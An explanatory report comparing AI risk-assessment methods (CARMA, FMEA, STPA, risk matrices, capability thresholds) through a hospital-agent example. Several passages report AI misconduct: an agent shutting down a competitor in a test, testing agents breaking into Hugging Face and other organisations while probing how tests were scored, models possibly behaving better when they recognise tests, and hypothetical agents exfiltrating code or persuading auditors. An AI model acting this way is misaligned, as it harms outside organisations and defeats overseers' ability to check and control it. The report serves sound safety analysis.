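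CARMA avoids most of that work by placing likelihood and severity in rough bands and by sampling the possible hazards instead of listing them all. Assessors can also choose a shallow version that covers only groups of aspects, or a deeper one that includes single aspects and interactions. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge the drawback of this choice but prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

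The objection is therefore strong against estimating every route in detail, but weaker against a quick search for the worst ones. But sampling brings back some of the original problem. Assessors choose which routes to examine partly by how severe they first seem, and they decide for themselves when they have examined enough, as long as they record why. They can still miss a route that seems minor or that nobody thinks of.

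We do not yet know whether CARMA's categories help people find more routes. Experts in risk assessment reviewed the method and liked how it breaks down scenarios, but the 2025 version of the tool was an early spreadsheet that had only begun user testing. A useful trial would give two groups of assessors the same AI system with several planted hazards, let only one group use the categories, and count the hazards each group finds.

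SaferAI's nine scenarios have the opposite weakness. A critic can dispute every stage, but the scenarios cover only cyberattacks, mostly of familiar kinds. Murray and colleagues mention experts who expect AI to combine new attackers, targets and methods, such as an AI agent that uses an AI worm to attack self-driving cars. Studying last year's ransomware would not reveal that combination.

To estimate the risk from all cyberattacks using a few scenarios, someone has to judge what share of the total harm those scenarios represent. If the nine scenarios caused $1 billion of harm a year, the total would be $2 billion if they represented half of it, but $10 billion if they represented a tenth. An error in that judgement could easily be larger than all the errors that experts removed by estimating each stage carefully.

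CARMA's summary has a different problem with totals. For each group of aspects, the tool reports the highest risk level among the scenarios, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious danger. But if there are ten independent routes to the same harm, each with a 1% chance of working, the highest figure is 1%, while the chance that at least one works is 9.6%. An assessor who has found all ten should combine their probabilities before calling the risk low.

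## Failures in which nobody intends harm

The hospitals in the running example could lose their backups even if no ransomware group attacked them. A technician might ask the AI agent that handles their computer faults to free disk space, and the agent might mistake a folder of backups for temporary files and delete it.

The agent could also carry out a request in a way that nobody wanted. For example, if a technician asks it to speed up the network at night, it may find that the backups use most of the capacity and turn them off.

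The combination could be unsafe even if every part works as designed. The hospitals have told the agent to pause backups whenever it repairs a server, and it does most repairs around midnight, when few people are working. The backup program starts at midnight and skips that night's backup if backups are paused. After a few weeks of frequent repairs, the hospitals have no recent backups.

A more accurate model would delete fewer folders by mistake. But it might be better at finding things to turn off, and it would not prevent the clash at midnight.

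### Harm from strong and weak performance

In CARMA's method, assessors search for the first two problems using what Wisakanto and colleagues call competence-incompetence analysis. For each ability, the assessors ask what could go wrong if the system competently does something people don't want, including when someone misuses it, and what could go wrong if it fails at something people do want.

Wisakanto and colleagues give examples of both at six levels of severity. At the lowest level, a system's broad knowledge leads to a new scam, which someone uses a few times to steal about $20 million. At the third level, a system with a flawed picture of cause and effect makes disastrous decisions while managing a financial market or a nuclear plant. At the highest level, one system creates new weapons of mass destruction, and another gives governments strategic advice with blind spots that lead to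 a catastrophe.

In the worst examples of incompetence, people have trusted the system with a great deal, presumably because it does most things well. Better performance can therefore increase the harm from errors. Suppose an early version of the hospital agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its tasks. Technicians give it 1,000 tasks a year, so it makes ten serious mistakes. A later version has an error rate of only 0.1%, so the hospitals give it 50,000 tasks a year and stop checking most of its work. It then makes 50 serious mistakes a year, and the staff catch a smaller share of them.

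Wisakanto and colleagues expect larger harms from AI systems that competently complete a task in an unwanted way than from systems that make errors. They also think these harms are harder to test for, because accuracy tests count known kinds of error, and nobody can list in advance every unwanted way to complete a task. The point about testing is convincing, but the claim about the size of the harms is a prediction.

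In some tests, AI systems have already succeeded at tasks in ways nobody wanted. A Japanese news report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, describes an experiment in which several of Anthropic's Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources. One agent, running the model Mythos 5, shut down a competitor. The experimenters had deliberately created extreme conditions, so the result doesn't show how often this would happen in normal use.

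### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the parts of a system, writes down how each could fail, and traces the effect on the whole system. She then judges how severe the effect would be, how often the failure is likely to occur, and how hard it would be to detect. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts FMEA, which starts from the parts, with fault trees, which start from the harm.

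In a common version, she scores each of these from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, and multiplies the scores to decide what to fix first. Part of the analysis for the hospital agent, with invented scores, might be:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | Stops recording the agent's commands | Staff can't see what the agent has done | 7 | 3 | 9 | 189 |
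| Network filter | Allows connections the agent doesn't need | Patient files could leave the hospitals | 9 | 3 | 6 | 162 |
| Language model | Mistakes backups for temporary files | Staff can't restore lost files | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Support system | Drops attachments from requests | Repairs take longer | 2 | 9 | 8 | 144 |

The detection score is useful because an analyst who considered only likelihood and severity might ignore the activity log. A broken log does no damage by itself, but it can hide every other failure. The product of the three scores is less useful. Deleted backups and dropped attachments both score 144, although losing the backups could close a hospital and losing the attachments is a nuisance.

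*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adapts the method to AI by extending the list of parts to data, outside tools, staff and management. A tool might stop responding or change the format of its output. Staff might accept the agent's work without checking it, or not know whom to tell about a problem. For each failure, the analyst also records likely causes, signs that would reveal it and measures to prevent or limit it.

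An analyst can also treat the model's training as a part of the system. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, training rewards a model for answers that trick its human reviewers, and the model later takes harmful actions to achieve its own goals. The severity is catastrophic, the occurrence "low but non-zero", and the chance of detection extremely low. This identifies the danger, but a developer can't set priorities from it without a rough estimate of how likely it is.

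The clash at midnight doesn't appear in the table, because neither the agent nor the backup program fails. An analyst could also list failures in how the parts interact. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) does this for groups of AI agents, and matches each failure to the arrangements of agents in which it is most likely. But an analyst looking at the agent and the backup program might still not think to compare their timetables.

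### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the idea that accidents happen when people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explains, a loss can occur even when every part of the system works properly. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out the method, which has four steps, in their *STPA Handbook* (2018).

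First, the analyst lists the losses that the people concerned would find unacceptable, such as the permanent loss of patient files. She then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the hospitals have no usable recent backup. She reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that the hospitals must always have a usable recent backup.

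Second, she draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands, to whom, and what information comes back. Technicians give the agent tasks, and the agent repairs servers and can pause the backup program. The servers report faults to the agent, and the agent reports finished repairs to the technicians. Nobody receives a report when the backup program skips a night.

Third, she takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe. For the command to pause the backups, she might find:

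| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't give it | The backup program copies damaged files over good ones during a repair |
| The agent gives it when it shouldn't | The agent pauses the backups to speed up the network |
| The agent gives it at the wrong time | The pause is in force at midnight, when the backups should start |
| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The backups stay paused after the repair |

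Fourth, she works out why each of these might happen. The agent might pause the backups at midnight because it has no access to their timetable, or because someone changed the timetable after the hospitals wrote the agent's instructions. The technicians might not notice because an alert goes out only when a backup fails, and a skipped backup doesn't count as a failure.

The hospitals could make every pause expire after an hour, have the program start any backup it has missed, and send an alert whenever a night passes without a backup. The alert would help even if the analyst had identified the wrong cause, since it would also reveal an attacker who had paused the backups on purpose.

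### What Mylius added to an existing safety argument

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent can read and change the company's code and use the web. Korbak and colleagues had already sketched a safety case for such an agent, arguing that safeguards would stop it from sending secret code outside the company even if it tried.

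Mylius listed six possible losses and 18 hazards. He followed one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company, through to its causes, and chose four unsafe actions as illustrations:

- Staff detect an attempt to send out code but delay the shutdown. The company wants to finish an urgent project, and the security team lacks the authority to overrule research managers.
- The command to wipe the agent's memory between tasks doesn't work because of a bug, and nobody has built a check that would reveal this.
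- A human auditor approves harmful work because the agent has persuaded them to, and nobody checks the auditor's decision.
- The agent carries information from one task to the next in a way that the designers hadn't considered.

Mylius concluded that the analysis had made explicit several causes that the sketch had not, and that addressing them would strengthen the safety case. A test of the software alone would not reveal the persuaded auditor, for example, because that failure combines a technical cause (the agent has some way to reach the auditor) with a human one (the auditor is open to persuasion).

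Mylius notes that Korbak and colleagues did not intend their sketch to be exhaustive, so it would be unfair to call these causes mistakes in the original argument. He also doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them. A trial like the one suggested earlier for CARMA's categories could show how much STPA helped.

Mylius also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. According to the trial's report, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This suggests that the method can be worth the engineers' time, but the judgement about the incidents was made in hindsight, and one of the report's two authors also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*.

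In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to a typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. For one method, they modeled the company from developers' published safety policies and the law, and looked for missing controllers. The documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment, but nobody who could cut it back or who was responsible for reporting incidents.

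Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have filled these posts without saying so. They also expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards.

### Why attack stages fit loss of control poorly

Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as a state in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They considered estimating this risk in stages, as Murray and colleagues did for cyberattacks, but found that no established catalogue like MITRE ATT&CK divides loss of control into stages. There have also been no catastrophic cases from which to estimate a rate, and tests of whether models tend to act against people's wishes are too immature to supply the missing numbers.

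A failure that nobody intends may not have stages. A ransomware attack has a beginning, and it ends if an essential stage fails. But a company could lose control of an agent gradually as reviewers approve more of its changes without reading them and managers give it more permissions, with no single approval that would count as the start of an attack.

The formula for expected annual harm also starts with the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes. But any flaw in a model is likely to affect all its copies, so they aren't separate actors in the way that criminal groups are. Suppose a model does a million tasks a year, with an average chance of one in a million that a task leads to a serious loss of control. If the tasks are independent, there is a 63% chance of at least one such event in a year. Now suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw,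 which would cause an event in one of every 10,000 tasks. The average rate is the same, but the chance of at least one event is only about 1%. If the flaw does exist, the expected number of events is about 100 a year.

Uplift doesn't work well here either. Without AI, the risk of losing control of an AI system is zero, so the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it is undefined.

Assessors could still use probabilities in Kaplan and Garrick's sense of degrees of confidence, but they would have even less data to base them on than the reactor analysts had. SaferAI had planned to extend its staged method to loss of control, but now says it is taking a very different and more qualitative approach there. One of its researchers is among Carlucci's co-authors.

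### From possible failures to "low" risk

STPA can give a developer a list of dangers, but the developer still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in periodic risk reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the company's policy calls for a report every three to six months, covering threat models, evidence, safeguards and risk analysis. He adds that readers have to trust Anthropic because it can change the policy at any time.

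Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that the company uses internally. One section deals with misalignment, which means that a model behaves in ways its developer and users did not intend. Anthropic sets out specific paths to harm, then argues through a series of claims. It separates misalignment that it knows about from severe misalignment that it may have missed, and separates problems that appear only in some contexts from pervasive ones:

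| Misalignment | Anthropic's claim about it | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Safeguards offer the least reassurance against unknown, pervasive misalignment, so a great deal depends on the claim that it is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. From any one of these alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

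Several moderate reasons can justify a strong conclusion, but only if they are at least partly independent. For example, a hypothetical assessor initially puts the chance that a model is misaligned at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. One reassuring result halves the odds, reducing the chance to 11%. A second, independent result halves them again, reducing it to about 6%. But if both results depend on the same doubtful test, the second adds nothing and the chance stays at 11%.

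Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If models behave better when they recognise a test, both Anthropic's tests of the new models and its good experience with earlier ones could be misleading.

The company rated the overall risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. ITmedia reports that the models' behaviour in tests, including cybersecurity tests, contributed to the change. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, says that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment remains low and refers readers to the August report for the argument. This avoids repetition, but a mistake in the August argument would also affect the September conclusion.

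In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside review of some of the reasoning, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could look for gaps in the argument but couldn't check the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but according to Jurkovic and colleagues, it removed nothing and its comments didn't change their conclusions.

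### The testing incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A brief independent investigation published by METR in August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

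No criminal was using these models, and the OpenAI agents succeeded at something their testers didn't want them to do. The incidents are a useful check on the methods described so far, because an assessor could have followed some of those methods perfectly without considering that the developer's own tests might cause harm.

| Method | Starting point | Place for harm from testing |
|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues' staged estimates | Human attackers | None |
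| PPOu | A malicious use | None |
| E-T-C | Environment, threat source and capability | Yes, if a test counts as an environment |
| CARMA | Features of the system | Yes |
| FMEA | Parts of the system | Yes, if the list includes the test equipment |
| STPA | Losses | Yes, if the analyst includes testing and outsiders' losses |
| Anthropic's risk report | Kinds of misalignment | Yes |

The first two methods leave out unintended harm because the assessor has to start with someone who wants to cause harm. NIST's draft guidelines and Clymer and colleagues' safety case are also about misuse. All of these can still be right about misuse, but a finding of low risk from any of them would not mean that the model is safe to test.

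STPA can cover the incidents, but Mylius's analysis left them out. He assumed that the company had already designed and tested its safeguards, and analysed only what happened afterwards. All six losses he considered were losses to the AI company, so damage to another organisation could appear only indirectly, as a lawsuit or harm to the company's reputation. He notes that a full analysis might include losses to other people. Carlucci and colleagues also count losses from the developer's point of view, to keep their analysis manageable.

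An analyst could fix this by listing damage to outsiders as a loss and treating the testers as controllers whose commands include starting and stopping a test. The analyst would then ask the usual questions about those commands, such as whether the testers could start a test when it isn't safe or stop it too late.

Anthropic's risk report covers how models are monitored and isolated during training and tests. But the company published it in August, after the incidents, so that coverage is not evidence that its method would have predicted them. The report's rating is also for catastrophic harm, and a "low" risk of catastrophe is compatible with several real break-ins. An organisation worried about break-ins therefore needs a separate estimate of that risk.

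Such an estimate may be easier to make than one for a catastrophic loss of control, because developers now have cases to count and should have records of their tests. If a developer found three break-ins in 60,000 test runs, the rate would be one in 20,000. But thousands of those runs might share one unsafe arrangement, so the developer should also count the separate arrangements it has used and how many of them led to a break-in.

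## Rough bands, risk matrices and thresholds

A developer that has estimated the chance of a break-in still has to decide whether that chance is too high. Many assessors turn the estimate into a rating, such as "moderate" or 6 out of 9, and the developer's policy sets an action for each rating. Rounding estimates to ratings can put two risks in the wrong order even if the estimates were right.

### CARMA's bands

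CARMA's method starts with a broad search for hazards and ends with a rating from 0 to 9 for each scenario. To get the rating, the assessor chooses a severity level and a likelihood level. The severity levels have these minimum values:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2: tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
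| 3: severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4: devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5: extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6: globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

Wisakanto and colleagues got the boundaries for deaths by multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55 and so on) and rounding the results. The bands therefore widen as the harm grows, from a 20-fold range of deaths in the first to a range of more than 140-fold in the fifth. They chose this pattern to reflect how harms from AI can spread through society, but they picked the starting number to give practical levels, so the widths are a convention.

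The damage figure for level 4 is probably a misprint. One death corresponds to $10 million at levels 1, 2, 3 and 5, but to only $1 million at level 4. If the intended figure is $400 billion, a $100 billion loss belongs in level 3, not level 4.

Nine levels describe the likelihood that the harm occurs within a set period, such as one or five years. Levels 8 down to 1 each cover a tenfold range, from "more than 1 in 10" to "between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million". Level 0 is for chances below 1 in a trillion, so chances between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million, such as one in a billion, have no level. Wisakanto and colleagues use dice rolls and poker hands to help assessors picture small probabilities, but they mistakenly swap four of a kind, which comes up about once in 4,000 deals, with a straight flush, which comes up about once in 72,000.

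The workbook then looks up the rating in this grid, shown here with the ranges for deaths:

| Chance | 1–20 | 20–700 | 700–40,000 | 40,000–3.5 million | 3.5–500 million | Over 500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
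| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Under 1 in 1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### One scenario from estimate to report card

To find the likelihood, the assessor splits the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified version with three:

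P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose a ransomware group might use hidden instructions to make the hospital agent lock patient files and backups, which could delay treatment and cause deaths. The assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent can do this. If it can, there is a 20% chance that some group will make it do so within the year. If that happens, there is a 5% chance that between 20 and 700 patients will die. The overall probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which gives a rating of 4.

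The same attack could also have a milder outcome. If there is a 60% chance that it causes between $10 million and $200 million in damage and few deaths, the likelihood of this outcome is 6% and the rating is again 4. The assessor can record both outcomes. The formula has no separate factor for the number of attackers, so she has to account for it when she estimates the chance of misuse.

When several assessors work on a scenario, they estimate separately, compare their reasons if they disagree, and then use the highest of the revised estimates. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this rule to avoid underestimating risks, but the rule makes the rating depend on team size. If each assessor independently has a one-in-three chance of choosing too high a band, a team of five has an 87% chance of giving too high a rating.

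The report card shows the highest rating for each group of the system's features and the highest rating overall, with separate columns for scenarios that arise from interactions between features. Assessors can also sort the scenarios by whether they could contribute to a breakdown in society, the economy, politics, the environment, infrastructure or public health. A second output counts the scenarios in each cell of the grid, and a third records the reasoning behind every estimate. On its project page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, PRA for AI advises users to always read the report card together with the other two outputs. This is good advice because a 4 on the card could represent one scenario or thirty.

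### Why use bands at all

An estimate of 0.5% for an event that has never happened looks more exact than the evidence allows. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that bands reduce this false precision and make estimates easier to produce. They add that people are bad at telling one very small probability from another.

In the hospital example, three experts might put the chance of deaths after a successful attack at 2%, 5% and 9%. All three estimates would get a rating of 4, so the experts would have no reason to argue about the difference. The bands help here because the difference does not affect the decision.

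But the estimate may fall near a boundary. If tests showed that the agent definitely could lock the files, the likelihood would double to exactly 1 in 100, the boundary between a 4 and a 5. The experts would then have to argue about small differences after all.

The assessor should also wait until the end to round. If she knew only that each of the three factors was between 10% and 100%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%, which covers three likelihood levels.

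### What Cox showed about risk matrices

CARMA's grid is a risk matrix, a table that converts a likelihood category and a severity category into a level of risk. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) examines the mathematics of these tables and identifies four limitations. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. Their categories are not a sound basis for dividing money among safeguards. Because people have to interpret the categories, two users can give opposite ratings to the same risks.

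The second limitation is the most surprising. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's simplest case, a matrix with two categories each for likelihood and severity. The matrix rates a risk as high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

In a version with invented numbers, a likelihood is high above 50% and a loss is high above $5 million. A hospital faces two threats:

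| | Chance in a year | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked billing system | 40% | $3.5 million | Low | $1.4 million |
| Defaced website | 70% | $0.5 million | Medium | $0.35 million |

The matrix ranks the website above the billing system, although the billing system's expected loss is four times as high. Both threats lie on a line along which the chance falls by 10 percentage points for every extra $1 million of loss. Every medium threat on that line has an expected loss below $1.25 million, and every low one has an expected loss above it. A manager who used the matrix to compare a medium threat with a low one on that line would therefore be wrong every time, while tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time. Cox called matrices "worse than useless" when more severe harms are less frequent. That pattern is common, partly because people work hardest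 to prevent the worst accidents.

Changing the ratings in the cells can't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proof, points out that combinations of likelihood and severity with the same expected harm form a curve, while the cells are rectangles. The curve therefore cuts through some cells, so part of a higher-rated cell can have less expected harm than part of a lower-rated one.

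Cox therefore set weaker requirements. Everything in the top category (red) must be riskier than everything in the bottom one (green), a small increase in both likelihood and severity must never turn green directly into red, and equal risks at the two extremes must get the same colour as far as possible. Only one arrangement of a three-by-three matrix with three colours meets these conditions. Cells with the lowest likelihood or the lowest severity are green, the cell with the highest likelihood and severity is red, and the other three are yellow.

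This arrangement is consistent, but if each scale is divided into equal thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible loss is green, the same colour as a 1% chance of a trivial loss.

Engineers still recommend matrices. A review in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, narrowed 527 papers that mentioned matrices to 30 that promoted them as good practice and demonstrated one. The review lists known flaws, including inconsistency about which risks are acceptable and range compression, Cox's term for giving very different risks the same rating.

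### What order-of-magnitude bands fix

A scale with equal steps suits AI risks poorly because it puts probabilities of one in ten and one in a million in the same lowest third. Each step on a logarithmic scale multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, argued that logarithmic scales reduce some of the problems with matrices and better distinguish hazards that differ greatly in size.

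They also limit how wrong the order can be. Suppose every band on both scales covers a tenfold range, and the rating is the sum of the two levels. Two risks with neighbouring ratings can be in the wrong order, but only if their expected harms differ by less than a factor of ten. If the ratings are two or more apart, the order is always right.

CARMA's grid lacks this guarantee because its severity bands are wider and its ratings do not rise evenly. A 50% chance of 600 deaths (300 expected deaths) gets a 5, while a 2% chance of 1,000 deaths (20 expected deaths) gets a 6. A 12% chance of 1,000 deaths gets a 7, two levels above the first case, although the expected number of deaths is only 120.

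Some reversals may be deliberate. A 1 in 50 million chance of 600 million deaths also gets a 6, though the expected number of deaths is only 12. Someone who thinks the collapse of civilisation is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over many accidents might want that result. The 5 and the 6 in the first comparison are much harder to defend, because the harms are of similar size and one is 25 times as likely.

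The bands also hide large differences within a cell. In CARMA's grid, two scenarios in the same cell can differ more than 200-fold in expected deaths, and more than 1,000-fold in the column for 3.5 to 500 million deaths. The ratings can therefore mislead someone choosing between safeguards. A safeguard that cuts the chance of a disaster from 9% to 1.1% removes most of the risk but leaves the rating the same. A developer that wanted better ratings would instead choose one that cuts the chance from 1.1% to 0.9%, which removes very little risk but lowers the rating by one in most columns.

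Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. They used logarithmic bands, and the more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The "low" category covered a 1,000-fold range of risk, but the matrix put no infection in the wrong order. They found reversals only after they filled a gap in the data with four made-up infections, based on a curve fitted to the real ones. Two of these were rated "medium", with calculated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with a calculated risk of 10 on the same curve was rated "low".

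They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to make them. Their result is mildly reassuring, but only the frequencies came from records. They had to assign the severity scores by judgement, in powers of ten.

Krisper (2021) lists 24 problems in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* and proposes replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That would not remove the guesswork for the scenarios in CARMA's workbook, because the same assessors would have to supply the numbers. But they have usually estimated a probability before they choose a band, and could easily write it down. A report that gives "4, from an estimate of 0.5%, with a plausible range from 0.1% to 2%" keeps the convenience of the rating and lets a reader check the order of the risks.

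### Thresholds on capability, risk and words

A threshold commits the developer to an action in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that their ratings could trigger further monitoring, compulsory safeguards or a halt to deployment. Most AI developers instead set their thresholds on what a model can do. For the company in the ransomware example, the options might be:

| Type of threshold | Example | What the company needs to know |
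|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can carry out a whole ransomware attack by itself | Test results |
| Estimated risk | Expected harm exceeds $50 million a year | Test results, attackers, safeguards and damage |
| Verbal category | The risk is "high" | What "high" means |

The first two can lead to different conclusions about the same model. With safeguards, expected harm was $46.7 million a year, which is under the limit. It rose to $80.0 million, which is over the limit, when half of the blocked groups were assumed to get the same help from another model. Without safeguards, it was $113.4 million. The model's capability is the same in all three cases, so the company can use a capability threshold to determine that it needs safeguards, but not whether its safeguards are enough.

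The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test for them before anyone is harmed. OpenAI could rate GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability without waiting for a rise in cyberattacks or predicting how many criminals would attempt them. A developer can also act before the evidence is conclusive, as OpenAI did with its precautionary "High" rating for GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders with access to the model can repeat such tests.

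The critics object that capability is only one part of risk, the hazard. OpenAI's label means that Astra could be very dangerous in the wrong hands, but it doesn't cover how many people could get past its safeguards or how much damage they would do. Wisakanto and colleagues class limits based on capability or the amount of training data as proxies that regulators could move beyond by requiring standard risk assessments.

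Developers also have to interpret their own thresholds. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nevertheless judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The two statements are compatible, since a model could help a great deal with known weapons and little with new ones. But the company that wants to release the model also decides what counts as "novel". OpenAI must similarly decide how many systems count as "many" and which of them are "well-defended".

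A developer could reduce this freedom by choosing the tests and pass marks before it trains the model, and by asking outsiders to judge borderline results. Switching to a risk threshold would not remove the freedom. In the ransomware example, lowering each of the four stage probabilities by a tenth of its value would cut the estimate of harm without safeguards from $113.4 million to $74.4 million, and each change would look minor on its own.

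Verbal categories leave the most room for interpretation. When Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", readers could tell the direction of the change but not its size. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 would matter much less than a rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

### The EU's code and older industries' limits

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines these approaches. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk, use at least state-of-the-art methods to model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity.

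The risk estimate can be a number, a probability distribution, a position on a risk matrix or a word such as "moderate". To decide whether a risk is acceptable, companies normally define measurable tiers based on capabilities, and they may add risk estimates or other measures. The code requires companies to consider the whole path from hazard to harm but sets no numerical limit on the harm, so two companies could comply with it while accepting very different risks.

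Aviation regulators also use words, but their guidance attaches numbers to them. The worse a failure's effects, the rarer it has to be. A "major" failure condition should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one no more than once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one no more than once in a billion. Under a safety goal the NRC adopted in 1986, accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. NRC staff also use a benchmark of one accident with serious core damage per 10,000 reactor-years, which for 100 reactors would be about one a century.

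Engineers cannot check the strictest of these limits just by counting accidents, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 333 years to reach a billion hours. But they can measure how often individual components fail. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours, that fleet will record about 30 failures a year, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate. If an accident requires two such components to fail in the same hour, and they fail independently, it should happen about once in 10 billion hours. The failures may not be independent, as the early reactor studies showed, but investigators can look for shared causes in the records of failures and near misses.

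AI developers can't do this yet. Wisakanto and colleagues note that, unlike most hardware, modern AI systems do not divide easily into mechanical parts with known failure rates, and that fine-tuning or a new release can change how a system makes decisions. Even if a model never changed, a developer would need about 3,000 years of operation without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 1,000. Running 3,000 copies for one year would not be enough, because the copies share the same flaws.

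## Checklists and scoring rules compared with professional judgement

AI developers have no record of catastrophes against which to check their assessments. Researchers on parole, psychiatry and surgery do know what happened after a prediction or a procedure, so most of the evidence on whether structure helps comes from those fields. A structured method could be better than an expert's unaided judgement in at least six ways:

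| Criterion | What it means | A test with the hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Estimates are close to the truth, and riskier cases get higher ones | Compare estimates with attacks on a copy of the network |
| Calibration | Events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time | Group many past estimates by the probability stated |
| Inter-rater reliability | Different assessors reach the same result | Have two teams assess the agent separately |
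| Coverage | Assessors consider the dangers that matter | Plant hazards and count how many they find |
| Openness to audit | An outsider can find the step she disagrees with | Give the written assessment to a reviewer |
| Effect on decisions | People choose better safeguards, and fewer patients come to harm | Compare hospitals that use the method with hospitals that don't |

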